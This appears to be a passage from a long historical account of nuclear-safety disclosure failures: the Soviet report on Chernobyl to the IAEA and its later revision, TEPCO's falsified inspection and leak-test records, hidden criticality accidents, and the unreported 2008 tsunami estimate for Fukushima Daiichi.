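More than 500 experts from 62 countries and 21 international organisations met at the IAEA in Vienna from 25 to 29 August to hear the Soviet account. *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues, 1986) called the prime cause "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the staff. It listed six violations, with a motive and a consequence for each.

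The Soviet experts named the steam effect as a shortcoming of the RBMK, and they admitted that its designers had not protected the reactor against such a combination of errors because they thought it impossible. But they did not explain the control-rod fault. The only trace of it is in a list of planned modifications, where they wrote that keeping all rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core would prevent a continuing increase in the reaction in the lower part of the core as the rods moved down. A specialist who already knew about the fault would have recognised it in this sentence, but others could easily have missed it.

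The secret July report and the public August one both listed the operators first among the causes, so Soviet officials did not invent that ranking for foreigners. They deceived mainly by omission. The papers for the IAEA meeting in Vienna omitted Shcherbina's warning about the rods and his experts' verdict on the whole reactor type. The Shteynberg commission later found that reports to the government had identified some of the design defects and breaches of safety regulations by early June, but the papers left these out too. Legasov, who had spoken frankly to the Politburo, was one of the 23 authors.

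The Soviet experts also misstated two rules. Abagyan and colleagues wrote that regulations forbade running the reactor with fewer than 30 rods' worth of absorber in the core. Shcherbina had told the Politburo that the minimum was 15, and that the chief engineer could permit operation below 26. Soviet experts also told the IAEA's advisers that the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but Shcherbina had described that limit as new. Both limits were introduced after the accident, yet the experts presented them as rules the operators had broken. They may have confused old rules with new ones, but both mistakes made the operators look worse.

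The Vienna report still disclosed a great deal. It included a minute-by-minute account of the accident and estimates of the radioactive release for individual days, with a stated error of plus or minus 50 percent. The estimated total, excluding inert gases, was about 50 million curies, or 3.5 percent of the radioactive material in the reactor. The report also described where the fallout had gone and how the injured had been treated, and it stated that 28 people had died of burns and radiation sickness by early July. By comparison, the government had still not admitted the 1957 explosion at Mayak.

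The casualty figures do not look like a simple cover-up either. The figure given at the meeting was 203 people with acute radiation sickness, all plant staff or firefighters. The secret minutes of 6 May recorded 367 cases, but some of those early diagnoses were probably suspected cases that doctors later ruled out.

The Soviet government made this account widely available in the West but never released it to its own citizens, the CIA noted. In November 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev that it made no sense for foreigners to know more about Chernobyl than Soviet citizens did. He was protesting because officials were obstructing the publication of a nuclear engineer's book about the disaster, according to Savranskaya.

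### How the IAEA accepted the account and then revised it

The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) had one week to write up the meeting in its first report, INSAG-1 (*Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, IAEA, 1986). INSAG praised the Soviet presentation as "frank and open" and largely adopted its explanation, but warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. The IAEA's catalogue describes the report as an "agreed report" prepared jointly with the Soviet experts.

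INSAG later acknowledged that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives. It also had no evidence for judging whether the operating rules suited the reactor. It nevertheless reported the supposed ban on running below 700 megawatts as fact, based on what Soviet experts had said in conversation.

The data released in Vienna, which included the control rod positions and the power distribution in the core just before the accident, helped outsiders find what was missing. Some analysts put these figures into their own models and found that the steam effect alone could not easily reproduce the surge the Soviet scientists had described, so they looked for another cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest the rod-tip effect publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged it at another conference in Vienna in 1987.

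INSAG published its revised account, INSAG-7, in 1992. The main changes were these:

| Subject | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts before the test | An operator's error | Cause uncertain; the control system may have failed |
| Switching off the emergency cooling system | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which he gave; it did not affect the accident, but it lasted too long |
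| Blocking the shutdown triggered by low water in the steam drums | A serious violation | It would have been allowed, but did not happen |
| Blocking the shutdown triggered by loss of both turbines | A crucial violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required it at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor |
| Too few rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, but more dangerous than INSAG had realised, for reasons the operators did not know |
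| Emergency insertion of the rods | Could not stop the surge in time | Probably a decisive contribution to the surge |
| Main emphasis | Operators' errors and violations | Design faults and a weak safety system, along with poor decisions by operators |

INSAG still condemned the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and for treating safety systems too lightly. But it also called the long failure to correct a known fault "reprehensible", and wrote that its first report would have been different if the Soviet experts had revealed the features of the rods in 1986.

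A critic in Nuclear Engineering International objected that INSAG-7 still relied on a false assumption about the temperature of the water entering the core. The critic had challenged that assumption in a 1987 letter to the head of the IAEA. The objection concerns how the reactor became unstable and does not affect the finding that Soviet officials knew about the rod fault and failed to disclose it.

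### The rest of the Soviet nuclear industry

Crews at the other RBMK plants needed the truth most urgently, because they were still running the same type of reactor. They soon received stricter rules on the position and number of control rods. The government also listed protection systems that crews were not allowed to switch off while the reactor was running. After a shutdown, a unit could return to full operation only if the chief engineer and a state inspector were present.

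The official explanation helped them much less to understand why the rules had changed. According to the Shteynberg commission, Soviet officials did not widely publicise the reactor's defects, even among Soviet scientists. After the Vienna meeting, the Kurchatov Institute approved a report that still gave the operators' violations as the primary cause, although it also said that the effect of the control rods' graphite displacers was the only explanation consistent with the available data. The commission also pointed out that the extensive changes to the reactors did not fit an official account that blamed the accident solely on the staff.

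The engineers went on to make substantial modifications. By 1992, Soviet officials had told INSAG that they had:

- replaced the control rods with a design that left no column of water beneath the graphite, and cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12;
- added a fast shutdown system with 24 extra rods, which could act in less than 2.5 seconds;
- installed up to 90 fixed absorbers in each core and begun using richer fuel, to weaken the steam effect;
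- put a display of the rod margin in the control room, and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

These changes dealt with the main faults that the Vienna report had played down or left out. But INSAG was careful to write that it "has been told" of most of the changes, because it was again relying on Soviet statements.

In July 1987 a court sentenced plant director Bryukhanov, his chief engineer, his deputy chief engineer and three others to between two and ten years in labour camps. The court admitted foreign reporters at first, then closed the trial to them. The CIA believed this was probably to keep testimony about design flaws secret. Yemelyanov, who had helped to design the reactor, lost his job.

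## TEPCO's falsified inspection records

TEPCO ran 17 reactors at three plants: Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. From the late 1980s, its maintenance staff kept cracks out of inspection records, gave false dates for when they had found others, and repaired some in secret. They did this although TEPCO was a private company in a country with a free press, and no secrecy order bound them. The government made the falsification public on 29 August 2002, more than two years after an inspector for an American contractor had reported one of the cases.

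### Cracks in the core shroud

TEPCO's reactors boil water inside the reactor vessel and send the steam to a turbine. The core shroud, a cylinder of large welded steel plates, surrounds the fuel inside the vessel. It separates the water flowing down outside it from the water flowing up through the fuel. The shroud does not contain the reactor's pressure, so a crack in it does not let radioactive water escape. But it helps hold the fuel in position so that the control rods can enter. A weld with a deep crack all the way round might give way in an earthquake, and the shroud might shift.

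The cracks come from stress corrosion, which requires susceptible steel, constant tension and corrosive water. The heat of welding makes some steels corrode more easily beside the weld, and the metal shrinks as it cools, which leaves that strip under tension. Hot reactor water contains enough oxygen to be corrosive. The cracks grow slowly, often along the weld and so around the cylinder. Operators can slow them by adding hydrogen to the water, which uses up the oxygen.

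Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an account by Japanese opponents of nuclear power, reports that operators in the United States, Sweden, Taiwan, Spain and Germany were finding such cracks around 1994. Operators abroad sometimes left small cracks in place, but Japan's technical standard in effect required a running reactor to be as good as new. Hanaoka's *東電虚偽記載事件にみる原子力発電の社会的な受容* (2007), a study of the scandal and public acceptance of nuclear power, describes how this standard fitted with the inspection rules.

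Each reactor shut down about every 13 months for a periodic inspection. Government inspectors checked the most important items, and the operator inspected other parts itself. The law did not require operators to report these results. The industry ministry (MITI, which became METI in 2001) later asked them to report flaws voluntarily, but never defined what size of flaw they should report.

TEPCO hired General Electric (GE) for much of its inspection work. GE's inspectors examined the inside of the reactor with underwater cameras and ultrasound, then often wrote one report in English and another in Japanese. In many cases, the cracks they found appeared only in the English report.

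### The 29 suspect cases

The fullest account is TEPCO's *当社原子力発電所の点検・補修作業に係るGE社指摘事項に関する調査報告書*, the investigation report it gave the regulator on 17 September 2002. It covers 29 cases that GE had raised, from 1986 to 2001. TEPCO accepted that its staff had acted improperly in 16 of them and found nothing wrong in the other 13.

Early accounts disagreed about the number of reactors. In its first announcement, TEPCO (2002) put the 29 cases at eight reactors. Two days later, The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002) reported 13. The case list in the September report shows that the 29 cases involved 13 reactors and that the 16 improper ones involved 11. TEPCO's initial figure of eight matches the number of reactors that still contained affected parts in August 2002, 11 parts in all.

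Nine of the 16 improper cases concern shrouds. In each, the Japanese report left out some or all of the cracks and possible cracks that GE had found. At Fukushima Daini 2, several of the marks disappeared when inspectors brushed the surface, and GE thought others were dirt or wrinkles from manufacture. But at Fukushima Daiichi 3, during the 1995–96 outage, inspectors found two cracks that ran almost all the way round the shroud and were up to about 30 mm deep. GE advised that the reactor could run until the next inspection. TEPCO did not tell the ministry about the cracks. It replaced the shroud during the 1997–98 outage and presented the work as preventive maintenance, as it later did at units 1, 2 and 5.

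In five cases staff reported a crack but gave a false date of discovery:

| Reactor and part | When TEPCO knew | Date of discovery it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Daiichi 1, steam dryer | Early August 1989 | 8 September 1989 |
| Daiichi 4, housing for neutron detectors | 1992 | 13 October 1997 |
| Daiichi 1, emergency spray pipe | October 1993 | 27 August 1999 |
| Daiichi 1, jet pump pipes | September 1996 | 26 November 1996 |
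| Daini 3, shroud | Signs in 1997, confirmed in May 2001 | 6 July 2001 |

A false date often required other false records. After finding the crack in the detector housing in 1992, TEPCO reported "no abnormality" to the government and asked the inspection company to change its data to match. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* identifies the company as Hitachi and cites its spokesman as saying that a senior official had agreed because TEPCO was a client. When the ministry asked for the old records in 1997, TEPCO's staff noticed that the alterations were visible, so they altered the records again to hide the earlier changes.

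TEPCO also hid some of its repairs. Daiichi 1 had four emergency pipes that would spray water onto the fuel if the normal cooling failed. One of them had a crack across about a third of a weld. TEPCO fitted metal clamps to all four pipes in case the crack grew and, partly on GE's recommendation, painted the clamps black to make them less noticeable. Two outages later, government inspectors were due to check two of the pipes, so staff removed the clamps beforehand and fitted new ones afterwards. They then removed the new clamps so that workers repairing another part wouldn't see them, and put them back when the workers had finished.

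In 1991, an access hole cover at Daiichi 6 had a crack running a third of the way around it. GE installed a temporary cover over the cracked one under a contract for decontamination work.

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator METI had set up in January 2001, judged the cases more severely than TEPCO's wording suggests. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002) reports that NISA thought TEPCO might have broken legal duties to maintain equipment or keep records in six cases, and might have failed to report as instructed, or reported falsely, in five. NISA considered five more to be poor practice and had no objection to the remaining 13.

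### The Daiichi 2 shroud, 1994 to 1998

The longest deception began during an outage in 1994, when GE's inspectors found a crack all the way round one weld of the shroud at Fukushima Daiichi 2. TEPCO told the ministry about it and fitted brackets to strengthen the shroud. During this work, inspectors found signs of another crack all the way round, near the bottom of the shroud, and several smaller ones. Ultrasound showed that the crack near the bottom was no more than 3 mm deep. TEPCO decided it did not need to report any of these, and the Japanese report mentioned only the crack the ministry already knew about.

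At the next inspection, in 1995–96, the lower crack measured up to 13 mm. TEPCO's *1F2－1 福島第一原子力発電所２号機－シュラウド*, the chapter of its investigation report on this case, explains why staff still kept quiet. They judged that the shroud was still strong enough. They also had no established way to repair a crack so low down, and expected that finding a repair method would take a long time.

In July 1998 the government received an anonymous tip that the lower shrouds of units 2 and 3 had cracks. Unit 3 already had a new shroud, but a ministry official stationed at the plant arranged to check the records for unit 2. TEPCO asked GE's subsidiary to delete every crack except the reported one from its old English reports, so that they would match the Japanese ones. The subsidiary complied, and the official examined the records in August.

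That October the ministry asked to see the welds of the old shroud, which TEPCO was replacing. The shroud was under water, so staff filmed it for the official. They placed a metal plate at the edge of the shroud's stand to hide the cracked weld from the camera. TEPCO later argued that the check did not cover this weld because it joined the shroud to its support, but admitted that staff had wanted to keep the crack from the government.

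The anonymous tip was correct, and the ministry followed it up within weeks. The inquiry failed because the official relied on records and pictures that TEPCO supplied. Nobody at the ministry seems to have asked GE, whose staff had measured the crack.

### The jet pump cracks, 1996

The false date for the jet pump cracks seems minor by comparison. Jet pumps sit between the shroud and the vessel wall and help drive water through the fuel. In September 1996, while replacing other pipes at Daiichi 1, workers found cracks in the bends of two of the ten pipes that feed these pumps. TEPCO believed nobody in the world had found cracks in that part of the pipes before.

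TEPCO's engineers spent two months working out whether the cracks were dangerous and how to repair them. They calculated that a pipe would not break even if a crack went right through it, and they chose to clamp the pipes and add hydrogen to the water. On 26 November the company told the ministry that it had found the cracks that day. It published the cause and the remedy a month later, and in January 1997 it received approval for the clamps.

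The reactor was shut down throughout, so the delay put nobody at immediate risk. But for two months the ministry and other operators did not know about a kind of crack that could also have been forming in running reactors. The false date hid this delay. TEPCO could present the ministry with a problem and a nearly finished solution, and the ministry had no chance to question the analysis while engineers were still undecided.

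The approval should also have led TEPCO staff to ask whether the secret clamps already on the same reactor's spray pipes needed the ministry's consent, since the ministry had treated clamps on the jet pump pipes as work that did. They did not ask, because they preferred to stay consistent with what they had done before.

### Two years between the tip and publication

On 3 July 2000 MITI received a letter from Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors for GE. He wrote that Daiichi 1's steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam, had six cracks, and that in 1989 he had to sign an inspection report that omitted them.

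The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day to ask about the allegations. TEPCO answered a day later, using the Japanese inspection report in its files, which showed only three cracks. In 1990, after the reactor had restarted, TEPCO had asked GE to delete the other three and backdate the report. The deleted cracks were in a ring that TEPCO had repaired by welding under water. It was the first such repair inside a Japanese reactor, and TEPCO had left it out of its repair records. The staff who replied in 2000 may not have known any of this. Even so, the ministry had relied on TEPCO to check the allegations against the very records that were said to be false.

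The investigation then moved slowly. GE's subsidiary replied that it had no documents on the inspection. Ministry officials visited the plant in September 2000, but TEPCO had replaced the dryer in 1991. In November, Sugaoka sent a second tip about a set of wrenches left inside a reactor. The ministry did not send TEPCO a formal written request until December. TEPCO spent part of the following months asking how the legal procedure for handling such tips was meant to work, and answered in August 2001 that it could not confirm the allegations.

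In October 2001 NISA told TEPCO that it accepted its answers but would check with GE itself. GE found an English report from 1989 and in February 2002 asked TEPCO for permission to hand it over, because their contract required confidentiality. TEPCO asked what the document was for and agreed about two weeks later. In March GE told NISA that it suspected alterations in other reports as well. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* records that GE informed the company of 24 more cases in May, and that TEPCO first described the cases to NISA on 7 August. NISA published the cases, by then 29 in total, on 29 August, one day after receiving TEPCO's final safety analysis of the parts still in use.

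NISA said it had needed time to protect the informant and had been unsure of its power to investigate. The first reason is hard to accept, because officials had given TEPCO the informant's name and private details. In November 2000 he had agreed that those involved could know his identity, but a review committee under the METI minister called the disclosure extremely inappropriate. The committee also found that officials should have contacted him early and should have sooner used their legal power to demand information from TEPCO. It criticised long periods in which the inquiry barely moved, and doubted that NISA had ever meant to publish promptly. METI disciplined six people, including the head of NISA.

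Nuclear Engineering International reported accusations that METI had colluded in hiding the cracks. The ministry did keep the allegations from the public and from the prefectures around the plants. But it also asked GE for its files after TEPCO had given a reassuring answer, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to suppress the case. The evidence fits deference to a large company better than a joint plan to deceive.

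### The containment leak test

TEPCO's September report did not cover the company's most serious falsification. The containment is the airtight structure around the reactor vessel, meant to hold radioactive material if the vessel or its pipes fail. To test it, engineers fill it with pressurized air and measure how much leaks out. At Daiichi 1, the leakage limit was 0.5 percent a day. The test was part of the government's periodic inspection, not a self-inspection.

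During leak rate tests in 1991 and 1992, staff pumped compressed air into the containment of Fukushima Daiichi 1 to make the leakage look smaller. In 1992 they also found a leaking valve and sealed it by a method the test procedure did not allow. Hitachi admitted that it had taken part. TEPCO confirmed the deception on 25 October 2002, about a month after the first reports of it. The company had hired five outside lawyers in early October, and they delivered their findings on 6 December. According to TEPCO's *原子炉格納容器漏洩率検査に係る問題について（最終報告）* (2002), the lawyers concluded that several TEPCO employees had been involved, but found no such manipulation at the company's other reactors.

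No radioactivity escaped, but NISA called the deception extremely malicious because staff had obstructed a government test of a vital safety feature. TEPCO could produce strength calculations for the shroud cracks, but nobody could say whether the containment had met the limit in those two years, because staff had destroyed the measurement that would have shown it.

### Whether TEPCO's explanation holds

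TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants* attributes the false records mainly to the outage schedule. Maintenance staff felt responsible for reconnecting "their" reactor to the grid on time. Reporting a flaw could delay this, because the threshold for reporting was unclear, the standards assumed equipment was new, and the ministry took a long time to approve unfamiliar repairs. Staff were also sure they understood nuclear power best, and came to believe they did not have to report anything harmless. They left flaws out of the records so that nobody could ask later why they had not reported them, and falsified more records to keep the records consistent.

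The complaint about the standard was fair. Nobuya Minami, TEPCO's president, said when he resigned that a rule against even the smallest flaw did not fit reality and put great pressure on staff. Academic experts on nuclear regulation agreed that it encouraged people on site to decide arbitrarily what counted as damage. Hanaoka blames the ministry for keeping the rule even though specialists knew it was unrealistic. Officials feared the public would see any tolerance of flaws as a favour to the industry.

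Later assessments also support the claim that many of the cracks were harmless. According to TEPCO's *当社原子力発電所の点検状況並びに補修の基本的考え方について* (2003), a government panel concluded in March 2003 that the shroud cracks needed regular checks but no immediate repair. TEPCO still decided to remove all but the slightest. The Japan Times reported that NISA allowed three reactors, including TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 3, to run with known cracks. The evidence of harmlessness was weaker for cracks in the recirculation pipes, which carry reactor water outside the vessel. Engineers had yet to confirm that an improved ultrasonic method could measure these cracks reliably, so TEPCO chose to replace the pipes or remove the cracks.

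But the as-new standard cannot explain all of the concealment, because staff reported some cracks while it was in force. In 1987 they found cracks in 20 of the 36 bolts that hold down the lid of the shroud at Daiichi 2, and in 1988 they found the same number at Daiichi 6. Both times they told the ministry and replaced the cracked bolts during the same outage. But they concealed the cracks at the base of the Daiichi 2 shroud, which they had no way to repair, and they disclosed the cracks in the detector housing and the jet pump pipes once they had worked out what to do about them. This pattern supports TEPCO's account of its motive. Staff were most open about flaws that would not delay the restart, whereas a regulator most needs to hear about flaws that nobody yet knows how to repair.

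The fact that the cracks were harmless does not excuse the deceit either. If staff were confident in their calculations, they could have shown them to the ministry. Instead, the people under pressure to restart the reactor decided alone whether it was safe. Nuke Info Tokyo pointed out that even NISA's reassurance in August 2002 relied on TEPCO's calculations.

Secrecy also kept engineers from learning more about the cracking. TEPCO removed cracked shrouds from four reactors at Daiichi and did not analyse the cracks in detail on any of them. Meanwhile, the industry was switching to 316L steel, which it thought much less prone to cracking. At Daini 3, whose shroud welds were of this steel, inspectors found signs in 1997 of a crack almost all the way round. GE had given TEPCO a Japanese report that recorded no abnormality and later offered to correct it. TEPCO declined, according to its *2F3−1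 福島第二原子力発電所３号機−シュラウド*. TEPCO reported the crack in July 2001. An open record in 1997 would have given other operators a reason to look for cracks in 316L four years earlier, though it would not have proved that the steel was failing.

### Resignations, shutdowns and new rules

On 2 September 2002, before the investigation was finished, TEPCO announced that its chairman, its president, the executive vice president for nuclear power and two senior advisers would resign. The mayor of Okuma, a town beside Fukushima Daiichi, complained that they were evading responsibility by leaving before the facts were known. The company later disciplined 35 people in its nuclear business. It blamed the organisation rather than individuals, and its *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) described the misconduct as "systematic".

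NISA did not seek prosecutions over the 29 cases. Its head said that TEPCO had replaced or repaired all the shrouds, so there was no clear current violation. TEPCO's case list does not support this, since five of the nine shrouds were still in place and the company described a repair to only one of them. The only heavy penalty was an order to keep Daiichi 1 shut for a year over the leak test. The time limit for a charge of obstructing the government's inspection had expired.

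On 20 September TEPCO reported eight more cases, this time in recirculation pipes that Hitachi and Toshiba had inspected. Tohoku Electric, Chubu Electric and the Japan Atomic Power Company also disclosed previously unreported cracks. NISA found no false entries in these three companies' records, although it thought they should have passed on some of the information.

TEPCO staff had hidden cracks to keep individual outages short, but the company then had to shut its reactors one after another for fresh inspections. Restarting them required the consent of local leaders, who no longer trusted TEPCO. By late March 2003, 14 of the 17 reactors were idle. The last was due to stop on 15 April, and all 17 then stayed shut until Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 restarted on 7 May. The reactors made up almost 30 percent of TEPCO's generating capacity, and the company got through the summer with old thermal plants,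 purchased electricity and appeals to save power. The prefectures of Fukushima and Niigata also withdrew their consent for TEPCO to use fuel containing plutonium.

New rules that took effect in October 2003 made self-inspections a legal duty, and a new public body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, began to review how operators carried them out. Operators had to include quality assurance in their safety rules, and government inspectors could arrive without notice. The government also adopted a standard for judging flaws in running reactors. An operator could leave a crack in place if it could show the part would remain strong enough as the crack grew.

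Nuke Info Tokyo objected that the change relaxed safety rules in response to a failure of regulation, and that it would reduce the safety margins of ageing reactors. Reduced margins are a real risk if operators underestimate how fast cracks grow. But the old rule had led operators to leave cracks out of the records while the cracked parts stayed in Japanese reactors. Under the new rule, an operator could admit to a small crack without automatically losing weeks of output, and the regulator could check the calculation.

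The new standard still depended on people recognising cracks. NISA admitted that its own inspectors had seen streaks on the shroud of Chubu Electric's Hamaoka 4 in 2001 and had not realised that they were cracks. The standard also could not reveal what TEPCO had hidden elsewhere. The 2002 investigation had begun with GE's files, so it mainly uncovered problems that GE had seen. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reported that TEPCO admitted in January 2007 to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002.

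## Accidents and warnings TEPCO had still not disclosed

After the 2002 scandal over its inspection records, TEPCO said it had created a system and a culture in which such misconduct would not happen again. The new rules applied to future inspections, but many older falsifications were still hidden in its files. A thorough search of those files began only four years later, after a scandal about a dam.

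### The review of old records

On 31 October 2006 Asahi Shimbun reported that Chugoku Electric had falsified data about one of its dams. The government told every power company to check its records, and within weeks it emerged that Chugoku had also falsified data on the hot waste water from a thermal plant. *Not Again*, a critical account by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, reports that the news reminded a TEPCO worker of similar "corrections" at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Staff at some plants had programmed computers to understate how much the cooling water warmed the sea.

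In November NISA ordered operators of all types of power plant to search their records. In January 2007 TEPCO admitted to 199 cases in which staff had falsified data or misled government inspectors. NISA gave the company until 1 March to identify the causes, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco must probe 199 plant check coverups* (2007). The cases involved 13 of TEPCO's 17 reactors, and 52 concerned emergency cooling, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Eradicate power companies’ fraud in evading inspection of nuclear power plants* (2007), an editorial from the Communist Party's newspaper.

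In May 1992, the day before a government inspector was due to test an emergency cooling pump at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 1, staff discovered that its motor was faulty. They made the control room show the pump running, and the inspector passed it. From about 1995 to 1997, staff at the same plant measured radioactive iodine on the wrong side of a filter, which made releases from the exhaust stack look smaller. World Nuclear News' *Tepco admits further data falsification* (2007) reported that in March TEPCO admitted to more cases, including a backup diesel generator that broke down during a trial in 1995 and an unrecorded emergency shutdown in 1992.

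A former manager of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa blamed strict rules, which he said had led people to think that only passing the inspection mattered. This may explain some cases, such as Fukushima Daiichi 1, where staff falsified steam pressure readings from 1979 to 1998 to match a specification that was later changed because it was unsuitable. Strict rules do not explain the pump, because no reasonable standard would have accepted an emergency pump that didn't work.

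TEPCO said all the cases predated its reforms. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center replied that whoever corrected the altered computer programs must have known about them. This is a good argument that some staff knew of falsifications in 2002 and said nothing, though it doesn't show that head office knew. The group also cited a wrongly set flow control device at Fukushima Daiichi 5, which went uncorrected from 1983 to 2005. TEPCO said nobody had noticed it, so that case may have been an honest error.

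Staff also risked much less by confessing to old offences than to recent ones. Dawn reported that the three-year time limit for punishing the falsifications had passed, but an official at METI told the press that any case since 2002 might justify revoking a reactor's licence. The lack of recent confessions was therefore weak evidence that the practice had stopped.

About ten days before the March 2011 earthquake, TEPCO told the regulator that it had failed to inspect 33 pieces of equipment at Fukushima Daiichi. According to Eco-Business' *Power company failed to maintain safety checks*, nobody had examined one power distribution board for 11 years, and inspectors had faked records of its inspection. Those 11 years included the 2002 scandal and the reforms that followed.

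### Chain reactions in reactors that were shut down

The most serious disclosures of the review came in March 2007, when Hokuriku Electric and then TEPCO admitted that chain reactions had started by accident in reactors shut down for inspection.

A shut-down reactor usually still contains enough fuel for a chain reaction, so its control rods must stay in place to prevent one. In a boiling water reactor, the rods enter the core from below, and water pressure moves them in and out. During an inspection, workers open and close valves in the pipes that supply this water. A wrongly set valve can let pressure build up on the side that pushes a rod out.

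The design allows one rod to be out of the core without a chain reaction starting. But if several neighboring rods slip out, the fuel around them can become critical, meaning that it sustains a chain reaction.

Hokuriku's Shika 1 reactor accidentally went critical for 15 minutes on 18 June 1999. Workers were preparing to test its shutdown function when three of its 89 control rods slipped out of position, probably because of a wrongly set valve. The lids of the reactor vessel and the containment were off, so two of the barriers that normally hold back radioactive material were open. The plant's manager decided not to report the event, and the plant kept no record of it, according to White's *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up*.

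Nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. Hokuriku later calculated that the surge in power could not have damaged the fuel. World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* reported that the event had a provisional rating of level 2, an "incident", on the international scale, which runs to 7. NISA learned of the event almost eight years after it happened and ordered the reactor to shut down that same day.

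A week after Hokuriku's admission, TEPCO disclosed that a longer chain reaction had probably occurred at Fukushima Daiichi 3 on 2 November 1978. Five of the reactor's 137 control rods had slipped out, and the reaction may have lasted seven and a half hours. At about three in the morning, an operator noticed an unusually high neutron reading but did not suspect the rods. At about eight, a member of the next shift saw the reading and checked the rods' positions, Japan Press Weekly reported. TEPCO found no mention of the accident in the plant's daily log and at first could not explain why.

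Rods had also slipped out without starting a chain reaction at Fukushima Daiichi 5 in 1979, Fukushima Daiichi 2 in 1980, Onagawa 1 in 1988, Hamaoka 3 in 1991 and Fukushima Daini 3 in 1993. These reactors belonged to three companies. By 1999 the industry had seen six rod slips in two decades, but no company knew about all of them. The operators said they had not been required to report slips that didn't trigger an emergency shutdown.

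The Japan Atomic Energy Commission and the industry ministry both said sharing this experience could have prevented the Shika accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality*. A report in 1978 would have required TEPCO to find out why the rods had moved, and engineers might then have recognised the later slips as a recurring fault. The 1993 event could have been even more useful to Hokuriku, although its staff might have ignored a warning. TEPCO changed its procedures after that event but did not tell the other companies, Japan Press Weekly (2007) reported.

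The Atomic Energy Commission, which advises the government, called the cover-up a refusal to join operators worldwide in learning from mistakes in *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public's Confidence in the Safety Assurance* (2007). The Shika manager had not reported an embarrassing event that had caused no harm, despite sharing other operators' interest in safety.

### The 15.7-metre tsunami estimate

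TEPCO did not give its 2008 tsunami estimate to the regulator for almost three years. Unlike the false inspection records, the estimate was a forecast whose assumptions TEPCO's engineers disputed, and nobody altered it.

The government had licensed Fukushima Daiichi on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres, the highest wave measured at a nearby port after an earthquake in Chile in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, and later to 6.1, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. This method considered only tsunamis that had left reliable historical evidence. The ground around units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the reference sea level.

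Also in 2002, a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along a long stretch of ocean trench, including off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. In 2008, during a safety review that NISA had ordered, TEPCO examined what this would mean for the plant. It took a model of an earthquake source about 200 km to the north, moved it to the sea off Fukushima, and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres.

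Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023) reports that a TEPCO subsidiary produced the estimate in March 2008, while TEPCO dates its calculations to April and May. Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, received the estimate in June 2008 and approved a plan to ask the civil engineers' society to review its method. *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), a news report based on a TEPCO press conference, says that his colleague Ichiro Takekuro had heard of the estimate by June 2010, but that the board never discussed it.

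TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* calls the calculation hypothetical because the society's method did not include such earthquakes off Fukushima and there was no agreed model of their source. TEPCO asked the society to work on one in June 2009, a year after Muto had seen the result.

TEPCO was not alone in doubting the 2002 warning. The government's accident inquiry interviewed several seismologists and found that experts had been divided over it. In 2006 the government's own disaster planners left earthquakes of this kind out of their plans, according to the inquiry's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. Few seismologists expected a magnitude 9 earthquake like the one that struck on 11 March 2011. The flooding reached about 11.5 to 15.5 metres around units 1 to 4, close to the 2008 estimate, but the earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO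 had modelled.

The inquiry nevertheless concluded that TEPCO should have taken precautions. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) explains that there is written evidence of only a few past tsunamis, and that one well above the design height could disable many safety systems at once. TEPCO could have moved some emergency generators to higher ground while the experts were still debating. Carnegie Endowment (2012) pointed out that European operators had strengthened their plants after a 1999 flood at the French plant of Blayais, and that Japanese operators knew about it.

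### What the regulator knew about the tsunami risk

In August and September 2009, TEPCO told NISA about a second tsunami estimate, of more than 9 metres, based on the Jogan earthquake of 869. NISA did not receive the higher estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. NISA said it then told TEPCO to improve the plant's defences quickly, but TEPCO denied receiving such an instruction.

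On 3 March TEPCO had also asked the education ministry to change a draft revision of the government's earthquake forecast. It wanted the text to say that the source of the Jogan earthquake was still unknown, and to avoid suggesting that such earthquakes happened often. The ministry agreed to consider clearer wording but rewrote the text after the disaster without making the changes TEPCO wanted.

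TEPCO's silence about the higher estimate comes close to concealment. The company was right to call the figure uncertain, but it could have reported it with that caveat in 2008, and NISA needed it to judge whether the plant was safe. Instead, TEPCO described only the lower estimate to NISA in 2009. But there is no proof that TEPCO meant to deceive, and the government's 2002 warning was public, so NISA could have asked what that warning implied for Fukushima.

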